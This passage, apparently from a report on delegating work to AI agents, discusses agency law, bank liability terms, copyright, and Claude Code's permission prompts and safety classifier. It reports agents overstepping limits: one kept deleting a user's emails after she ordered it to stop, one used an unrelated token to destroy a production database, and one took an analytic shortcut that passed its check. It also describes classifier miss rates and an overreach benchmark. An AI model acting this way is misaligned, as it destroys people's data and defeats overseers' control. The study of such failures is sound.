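Suppose Ruth gives Karl's job to an AI agent, which orders the oven for $12,000. If she had typed the wrong price herself, the seller could normally hold her to it, and on the instrument view the software's purchase is the same kind of mistake. An instrument has no authority to exceed, so her $10,000 limit doesn't help her against the seller. Her "fine" changes nothing either, because there is no unauthorised act to ratify. She could recover the loss from Karl but not from the software, though she might have a claim against the software's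 provider if the terms of service allow one. The instrument view can therefore leave Ruth worse off than if she had hired an unreliable human, even though it seems to put humans firmly in charge of their tools.

Courts have been unreceptive to companies that treat software as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this case along with *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed against a vendor of AI screening software. The claim treated the vendor, not its software, as an employer's agent.

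*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, considers several such arrangements. In one, a novice author signs up with a literary agency, which has an AI agent pitch her book to hundreds of publishers. The agency is her legal agent. In another, a traveller asks an airline's own AI agent for a flight under $300. The software may serve him well, but it belongs to the other side of the deal, so he is at best a third party. A program that updates someone's blog under his own name creates no agency relationship. Dana's case is closest to the blog, since the caterer and the speaker received messages from her account.

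The paper also argues that the literary agency's software is not a subagent (an agent whom another agent appoints), because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put her interests ahead of the agency's, and the software can do neither.

### A guide, a specification or a bad fit

Even if software can't be a legal agent, agency law might still help people design and govern it. Kolt uses it to identify what can go wrong. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Anyone who knows agency law will ask whether the agent may use any platform it chooses, when it must report back, and whether it may delegate work to others. It would have helped Ruth to ask Karl the same questions.

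Kolt is less hopeful about the remedies. People usually control human agents by paying them well, watching them and suing them, but he argues that these methods may fail with AI agents, which work at superhuman speed and scale and whose decisions can be impossible to interpret. A commission gives Karl a reason to look harder for a cheap oven, but it isn't clear how one would motivate a program. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and to settle who is liable for them.

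In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for ways to do both in code. They advise against applying the law to software directly. One of their main tools is the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. A payment API that rejected anything above $10,000 would have prevented the oven purchase, whereas the law could only determine whom Ruth could sue. Desai and Riedl also find that computer scientists have neglected the duty of loyalty and the rules on conflicts of interest, and want developers to train agents to follow both.

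A price cap works well because the interface can check whether a purchase exceeds it. The harder disputes about authority are usually over things the interface can't check, such as whether the oven suits the bakery. An interface could have blocked every cancellation that Dana's agent tried to make, but it couldn't have blocked only the ones she wouldn't want.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, think the fit with agency law is too poor for software to take Karl's role. They give three reasons:

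- **Too many parties shape the agent.** A company trains the model, another may host it, a developer wraps it in instructions and tools, and the user adds a prompt. The user can't see or change most of this.
- **The agent can't fulfil a legal agent's duties** of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. In tests they cite, AI agents handed over 124 e-mails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner called the request urgent.
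- **Liability can't deter it.** It has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

Human agents have also had teachers and former bosses, and often work for firms with other clients, so the number of parties matters less than whose instructions take priority. If Ruth's instruction conflicts with the developer's, the software is generally built to follow the developer's, and she may never learn of the conflict. Karl owes his loyalty to Ruth, and would breach it by making a secret arrangement with the seller. But complete loyalty to the user isn't obviously desirable in software. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that it would produce an AI agent that carries out illegal and harmful orders.

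The deterrence point seems the strongest. But the duties could still be useful, because a court could impose them on the provider, which does have assets. Cheong and colleagues themselves want the law to redistribute liability among the companies that build and run AI agents.

### Contracts that no human has seen

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without anyone reviewing what it does. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no one knew what they did or what terms they agreed to, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. So the fact that Ruth never saw the order for the oven is no defence.

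An electronic agent isn't an agent in the Restatement's sense. The drafters who defined "electronic agent" considered it a tool, and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. They foresaw that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition. The more cautious federal statute on electronic signatures upholds contracts made by electronic agents only if their actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound, but it doesn't define when they are.

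Under the model law, a person who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's program may be able to cancel if the program gave her no chance to correct it. This protection does not cover Ruth, because her own program made the error. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps mainly when the other side knew or should have known that something was wrong.

A court in Singapore had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. In 2017, after an error at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, B2C2's trading software sold ether there at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. The Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. It decided that the knowledge of B2C2's programmer counted, and the programmer hadn't known that the buyers would be making a mistake. The court could look to the programmer because the software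 always did the same thing in the same circumstances. It is much harder to say whose knowledge counts when a language model works out its own offer.

Vogel (2026) describes a smaller accident in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* The investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. A human assistant told only to look would have had no actual authority to book. But a restaurant that receives an ordinary booking in a customer's name has no reason to suspect that the assistant lacked authority, and under the rules for electronic agents the restaurant has a good argument that Yeh owes the fee.

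According to Vogel, California now bars companies that use AI from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### Who pays when the agent has the password

In 2026, several large American banks settled the question of payment themselves by changing their terms. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated in March, covers any software that acts on a customer's behalf, however autonomous it is. If a customer gives the software her login, the bank will rely on its actions "as if they were taken by you personally" and treat them as evidence that she authorised them. The bank accepts no duty to check. The customer must monitor the software and is responsible if it misreads her instructions or "exceeds the authority you gave it".

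That last clause goes beyond apparent authority. The oven's seller needed a reasonable belief, based on something Ruth had done, that Karl could sign, whereas the bank has arranged in advance that the password will be enough. Blycha and colleagues point out more generally that technical authorisation shows that software could get in, but not what legal authority it acted under. JPMorgan Chase doesn't claim otherwise. By writing "as if", it concedes that the customer may not have taken the action, but its terms make her pay anyway.

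Citi (2026) added a section to its online agreement in November that cautions customers against using outside AI agents and makes them responsible for what the agents do. Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, repeats a TechCrunch report that Citi's customers also bear the loss if someone hacks the agent, but don't take on this extra liability when using Citi's own agents. PNC and Citizens issued similar warnings. So did Bank of America, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

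In October, Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or carry out transactions. Bank of America wanted a human to approve money leaving an account while it worked out who is liable. Albu also mentions a commercial motive for the restrictions, since the banks have told regulators that AI agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more.

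Terms of service can't take away the rights that the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers. Under the main one, as set out in Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026), a customer owes nothing for unauthorised transactions if she reports them within 60 days of the bank sending the statement. But if she lets "another person" use her login, she is responsible for everything that person does, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop. These rules cover consumers, not businesses, so they wouldn't apply to Ruth's bakery account.

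A consumer who gives an AI agent her bank password seems likely to bear the loss from its mistakes, whether or not the agent counts as "another person". If it does, she is responsible because she gave it the password. If it is only her instrument, the bank can say that she made the transfer herself. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, also warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, though its members benefit from that reading. If a hacker steals the password from the agent, a term that makes the customer pay for the theft looks more vulnerable to challenge, because she never gave the thief her password. California is already scrutinizing the banks' terms, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

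The brokerage Robinhood keeps an AI agent's money in a separate account, lets the customer set hard spending limits, and provides a button that shuts the agent off, American Banker reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The customer still assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". This is fairer than putting the same risk on someone who can only watch the agent, because a Robinhood customer can limit her losses in advance.

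### Prompting a picture

Contract law can treat an order as Ruth's even if she never saw it, because the test is what the seller may rely on. Copyright depends on who created a work, so a user's instructions matter much less.

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office published the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, on whether people can own the copyright in what AI systems generate for them. The Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control to make them the authors of the output. One of its examples is a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system produced all of that, but it also determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, which the prompt didn't specify, and added a human hand holding the newspaper.

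The Copyright Office regards a prompt as an instruction that conveys ideas, and copyright protects only the way someone expresses an idea. A customer who gives a painter detailed directions but has no influence over how the painter carries them out isn't the painting's author, and the Office reasons similarly about software. Revising the prompt many times doesn't make the user an author, because it produces more pictures without giving her more control over how they are made. Choosing one picture from several doesn't either, for the same reason. A user can, however, own what she contributes herself, such as a drawing of hers that remains visible in the output, a creative arrangement of generated pictures, or changes she makes to a picture afterwards, if they are creative enough.

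So the Office treats a yes or no as a decision about whether to accept work done by someone or something else. Similarly, the patient who lets the neurophysiologist raise her arm permits the movement but doesn't make it herself. The Office says it could reach a different conclusion about future systems that give users more control over the details.

Jason Allen is testing this view in court. He used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and told the Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts. The Office refused to register the picture because he wouldn't disclaim the parts that Midjourney had generated. Allen sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024 (*Allen v. Perlmutter*), and in 2025 he asked the court to rule for him without a trial. He argues that his prompts directed the picture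 closely enough to make it his own work.

If Allen is wrong, that doesn't make Midjourney the author. In a separate case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. Much of a prompted picture may therefore have no legal author, even though a person asked for it, chose it and paid for the software that made it.

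## Permission prompts in a coding agent

People who program with an AI agent spend much of the day approving or rejecting what it produces or proposes. Anthropic has published figures on how carefully they do this.

### A prompt before every command

Suppose Leila, a software developer, tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some of Leila's branches exist only on her computer, and others are on a server her whole team uses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which the agent took this request to include the shared branches. It selected branches whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

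Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Under that default, Leila would have seen the deletion command and could have refused it, if she had noticed from a line of code that it reached the shared server.

Many users reduced the number of prompts they saw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice allows almost anything.

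### What the classifier judges

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. It replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode on every plan.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, where the user can usually reverse the changes. The classifier checks the rest, mainly shell commands and anything that uses the network. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The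 agent therefore can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it.

The classifier has to judge both what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier would block the deletion of the shared branches because Leila's request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and she may have meant only the branches on her own computer. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) wouldn't clear a block unless she also named the branch, and her permission would normally cover only that one action. If she says "don't push", the ban lasts until she lifts it, although it can disappear if Claude Code drops her message when condensing a long conversation.

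If this rule applied to every action, open delegation would be impossible, because an agent that works out the means always makes some choices itself. Anthropic applies it mainly to a list of dangerous actions, such as destroying data, exposing secrets or changing shared systems. Leila's agent has about as much freedom over smaller choices as the agent that booked Jonas's trip.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. It also asks when a rule she has written requires a prompt, and the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project.

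Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and it blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. But it missed 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission, as the agent did with Leila's branches.

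### 143 catches against 937

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them. A perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of the prompts if 97 commands in 100 were fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, supposedly for a study about coding. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no damage.) The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the danger, which is enough to fill in the rest:

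| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had also reviewed every command, they and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Fatigue seems to be part of the reason the testers would have added so little. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after answering fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

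### What a company can show about its own product

Only Anthropic could have produced the 97 per cent figure, because outsiders can't see its users' sessions. The experiment measured what people did, which makes it a better test than most surveys and good evidence that permission prompts, as people ordinarily answer them, stop very little.

The study is weaker evidence about how well developers protect their own work. The testers were in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't harm them, and they may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Low stakes don't obviously explain why they got worse during a session, though people who click quickly would also reach fifty prompts sooner. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the study. A reviewer who refused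 everything would catch every dangerous command, although the 0.4 per cent figure from the earlier test suggests that the classifier wasn't doing that.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because the work was risky.

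Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product and advertises that customers who use auto mode complete more work. It also chose to compare the classifier with an average user clicking through prompts, and the classifier looks excellent by that standard. Its engineers conceded in their earlier article that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

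### What other researchers found

Most of the independent evidence indicates that people approve many actions without looking. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was only slightly lower, at 61 per cent, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was higher among those who had heard of security incidents or bad practices involving agents than among those who hadn't (70 per cent against 43), and differences in how much they used agents didn't explain the gap. These are self-reports, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* attributed approving without much thought to being in a rush to finish something.

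*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by humans didn't rise over the same months. The agents may have improved, which would make some of the extra trust reasonable, but the study didn't measure the code's quality directly. Even at the end, the reviewers approved far less often than people do at a permission prompt. Reviewers can read and test a finished change, whereas people at a permission prompt have to judge a command before it runs.

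Yan's experiment is the main evidence that permission prompts can work. Participants who decided on every action blocked excessive ones more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. But Yan's participants made few decisions, and many of the actions were excessive. Their prompts also described the consequences in plain language, for example that the agent was about to post publicly that the user was travelling. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad line of code among many good ones. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but together they suggest that people can use prompts well when the prompts are few and easy to understand.

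### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users give up approving actions but don't seem to give up control entirely. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy in practice, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one user message and the next stop.)

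Anthropic's interpretation is that people move from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in. That would make them more like Frankfurt's coasting driver, who guides the car by being ready and able to intervene. Wu and colleagues offer some support, since 57 per cent of the developers they studied said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Someone who approves each action can object at the prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. And not every interruption corrects a mistake. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), but 17 per cent came from people who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. The figures are averages, so they can't show that the people who stopped approving are the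 ones who interrupt. Even if they are the same people, nobody knows how many were watching during the 91 per cent of turns that they let run.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. There is now good support for not requiring approval of every action. But being in a position to monitor and intervene is a demanding standard, and the interruption figures don't show that people meet it.

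### Is a reflex yes a decision?

Leila certainly acts when she presses yes. If Davidson is right that one action can have several descriptions, her action may be intentional under the description "getting rid of this box" but unintentional under "letting the agent delete the team's branches".

Whether she exercised any judgement about the branches depends on whether a worse command would have got a different answer. Late in a session, the testers approved about 95 per cent of dangerous commands, and users in general approve 97 per cent of all commands. These figures come from different people, but suppose they both described Leila, and that one command in a thousand is dangerous. The proportion of dangerous commands among those she approved would be

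$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.97} \approx 0.00098$$

or 0.98 in a thousand. Her approval would tell us almost nothing about whether a command was safe.

An experienced driver changes gear out of habit, but she is still the one changing gear, and she would notice at once if the lever stuck. The testers also answered prompts out of habit, but after fifty prompts they mostly no longer noticed when something was wrong, and that is the problem.

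Approving a prompt by reflex can still express an earlier decision. Leila may have considered what the agent could damage in this project, decided that she could live with it, and clicked through the prompts on that basis. Her agency then lies mainly in the policy she adopted, as Miriam's did when she set rules for her diary, and she clicks only to keep the agent running. If she never considered the possible damage, her clicks express no such decision. A court might still hold her to her approvals, since the knowledge rule covers only ratification.

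### Approving a plan instead of forty commands

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the code and proposes changes but normally can't edit it until the user approves. In Leila's case, the agent might propose deleting the fourteen branches on the shared server that nobody has touched since March. She can approve the plan, say what to change, or open it in a text editor and rewrite it herself.

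Approving the plan gives her a better claim to authorship of the deletions than approving forty commands would. The plan states which branches will be deleted and why, and she has views about both. Forty commands would show her each deletion but not the rule that selected the branches, so she could approve them all without considering whether March was the right cut-off. In Bratman's terms, the plan can become part of what she intends, and the commands then fill in the details. She can also suggest changes to the plan rather than only refuse it, which the patient whose arm the neurophysiologist raised could not do.

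People already concentrate on planning decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical user message led to around ten actions by Claude.

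Users who knew more about the task handed over more of the work. Each message from an expert set off about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice. Expertise here means knowing the subject, not knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which rules her accounts must follow. Her instruction rules out many results she wouldn't accept, so she may have more influence over the outcome than a novice who supervises every step. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with at least intermediate knowledge.

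The decision counts need some care because a model identified the decisions, assigned them, and counted them all equally. Deleting a shared branch and naming a file would each count as one decision about execution.

Plan approval has its own weaknesses. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people's answers depend on what a plan contains, but rejecting a plan before work has started wastes little effort, and often it may just mean "keep planning". *Waypoint* (2026) reports a higher approval rate, 82 per cent, for coding plans from a system called HULA, and cites evidence that reading a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a particular command. For example, if the agent's search pattern also matches a branch that a colleague is using, the agent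 may delete that branch even though Leila's plan was sound and didn't include deleting it.

In Claude Code, the first approval option is normally "Yes, and use auto mode". By choosing it, Leila decides both what the agent will do and who will check that it does so. She may have thought hard about what the agent will do without considering who will check it.

### Whether the classifier is a second delegate

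Anthropic introduced auto mode as a setting in which Claude makes permission decisions "on your behalf". This sounds like a second delegation, with one model doing Leila's task and another, the classifier, checking it for her. The classifier has some discretion because it has to interpret what she meant.

Checking whether someone has given permission is different from giving it. A bank clerk who compares a finance director's signature with the one on file is checking that the director authorised the payment, not deciding to make it. Under Anthropic's rule, the classifier's job is closer to the clerk's. If it correctly finds that Leila authorised a deletion, the authority comes from what she said. If it mistakes "clean up" for permission, its approval doesn't make the deletion authorised. Leila can authorise something new when she answers a prompt herself, but the classifier can't unless she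 has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

The comparison with the clerk fails for actions that Leila never mentioned but the default rules allow, such as installing software the project already lists as necessary. For these actions, the classifier applies a policy that Anthropic wrote. If Leila read about auto mode and switched it on, she adopted that policy, and it is fair to call this a second delegation. Since August, though, many people have started a session and found auto mode already on, with a single notice to tell them. Anthropic chose the checker and they didn't object, so they are in much the same position as Dana would be if her software's default settings let it answer speakers without her knowing.

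### The case for keeping the prompts

Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A classifier that misses 17 per cent of real overreach is a poor substitute for an attentive expert. A developer may also know something that isn't in any message, such as that a colleague is presenting from one of the old branches tomorrow.

Prompts can also help people steer. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people worked with an agent on multi-step tasks. Confirming the agent's work at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants strongly preferred it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) goes further, concluding that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards is not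 enough.

Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent wanted a check-in before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode's default rules block many such code changes, which fits the first preference fairly well. But auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so it fits the second badly. The classifier has least to go on when an instruction is ambiguous, and a short answer from the user would settle the matter.

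Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This is sensible, but fewer prompts don't guarantee more attention. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions that reached them, compared with 40 per cent for people who decided on every action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

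Some critics would rely on neither people nor a classifier. In the blog post *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) objects that AI-based safeguards are unpredictable by nature. Willison prefers a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Some later evidence favours the classifier. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But a sandbox also covers attacks that nobody has thought to test. It wouldn't protect Leila's branches, though, if her work requires access to the shared server.

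### Oversight in a fly laboratory

All of these arrangements are designed to stop harmful or unauthorised actions, but an agent can also do the wrong thing without doing anything dangerous. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a Data & Society report, describes a case from a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed separately and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer was within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

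A permission prompt or a classifier probably wouldn't have caught this, because the analysis posed no threat and was within the task, and each command could have looked reasonable. But a scientist who published the result as her own would be claiming a method she hadn't used.

Passi and Singh argue that people who give an agent a goal let it make decisions as well as take actions, and that the usual safeguards cover only part of what they delegate. They say that to oversee an agent effectively, people need to know what it can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over its behaviour, and be able to step in before a failure matters. Developers tend to provide ways to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Full logs don't solve this. In one study they cite, five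 agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

The result is what Passi and Singh call nominal oversight, in which a person appears to supervise but lacks the means to. That person may become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a failure that others shaped. A record showing that Leila pressed yes makes it easy to blame her for the lost branches, even if the prompt gave her little chance of understanding what would happen. Auto mode avoids that misleading record, though it does little to help her understand what the agent is doing.

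The fieldwork can't show how common such failures are, because it covers a laboratory that was testing agents rather than a sample of people using them at work. But the fly case shows that someone could approve every step and still not know how the agent did the job.

Passi and Singh want developers and employers to share the burden, and to add friction deliberately at points where a person can judge something. For example, when an agent analysed how a fly walks, a researcher in the same laboratory looked first at a simple plot of its left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. He could check this in seconds without reading any code. Leila's equivalent would be a list of the fourteen branches, with each branch's owner and the date it last changed.

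## An inbox and a database deleted without permission

Dana never told her AI agent what to do about lunch, so it is hard to decide whether she had authorised it to cancel. In two widely reported incidents from 2026, agents crossed much clearer limits.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that ran on a Mac mini and took instructions from her phone. For weeks it had handled a small "toy" inbox as she wanted, and then she gave it her real one. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced with her screenshot.

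The real inbox was far bigger. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which holds both the user's messages and the e-mails an agent reads. When the window fills, the software replaces older material with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. Yue believes the summary left out her instruction to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts at her request. Without the instruction to wait, the agent may have treated this inbox as one more to clear.

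At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them labelled "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of e-mails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She was ready to intervene but could not do so effectively. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only the word "stop". If they were right, she had a working way to stop the agent but didn't know how to use it.

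Compaction may explain the first deletions, but it can't explain why the agent continued after Yue objected. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, though she said afterwards that she might have missed one. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when she asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." This is only weak evidence against the theory that the rule had vanished, because a language model may agree with the premise of a leading question.

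### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data those firms relied on. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

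The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that a program presents like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single request. The request deleted the volume, which held the production database, and the volume's backups. All this took nine seconds. According to the accountants' body ICAEW, Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing.

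The task permitted the agent to work on the staging environment. Crane had created the token so that his company could add and remove web domains. But Railway's system accepted the token for almost anything, including deleting live data, and Crane says nothing had warned him of this. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could have created narrower tokens, though the steps for creating one didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. The narrower tokens he describes mostly limit which projects or environments a program can reach, so one that covered the live service's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

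The agent also had written rules. Asked to explain itself, it quoted one that told it never to run destructive "git" commands unless the user explicitly requested them. Anyone who understood the purpose of that rule would also apply it to deleting a storage volume, even though that isn't a command in git, which is software for managing versions of code. The agent's explanation needs some caution, since Futurism, a technology news site, points out that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis. The agent's admission that nobody had asked for a deletion is easier to trust, because Railway agrees.

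Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. Railway's dashboard had always given people 48 hours to undo a deletion of this kind, but deletion requests sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to those requests too.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Two famous accidents can't show how common such behaviour is. Researchers from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina tried to measure it in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026). They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and developed them into 286 test tasks in areas such as travel, finance and office work.

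Each task has what they call an authorization contract, made up of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of specific acts outside the instruction. An agent exceeds its authority if it performs any act on the list, even if no harm follows. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but exceeds its authority by also posting a reply from the user's account that contains sensitive code. The researchers deliberately left the forbidden acts technically possible, because being able to delete a file isn't the same as having permission to delete it. A simulated user was available throughout, but replied only if the agent asked something.

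They tested four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model ran at two levels of reasoning in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the runs.

| Comparison | Runs in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
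| Best and worst of the 24 combinations | 10.5% and 26.6% |
| Low and high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% |
| Forbidden act directly harmful, and not | 17.9% and 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the material, and ordinary pressures | 17.6% and 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, and didn't | 14.0% and 21.6% |

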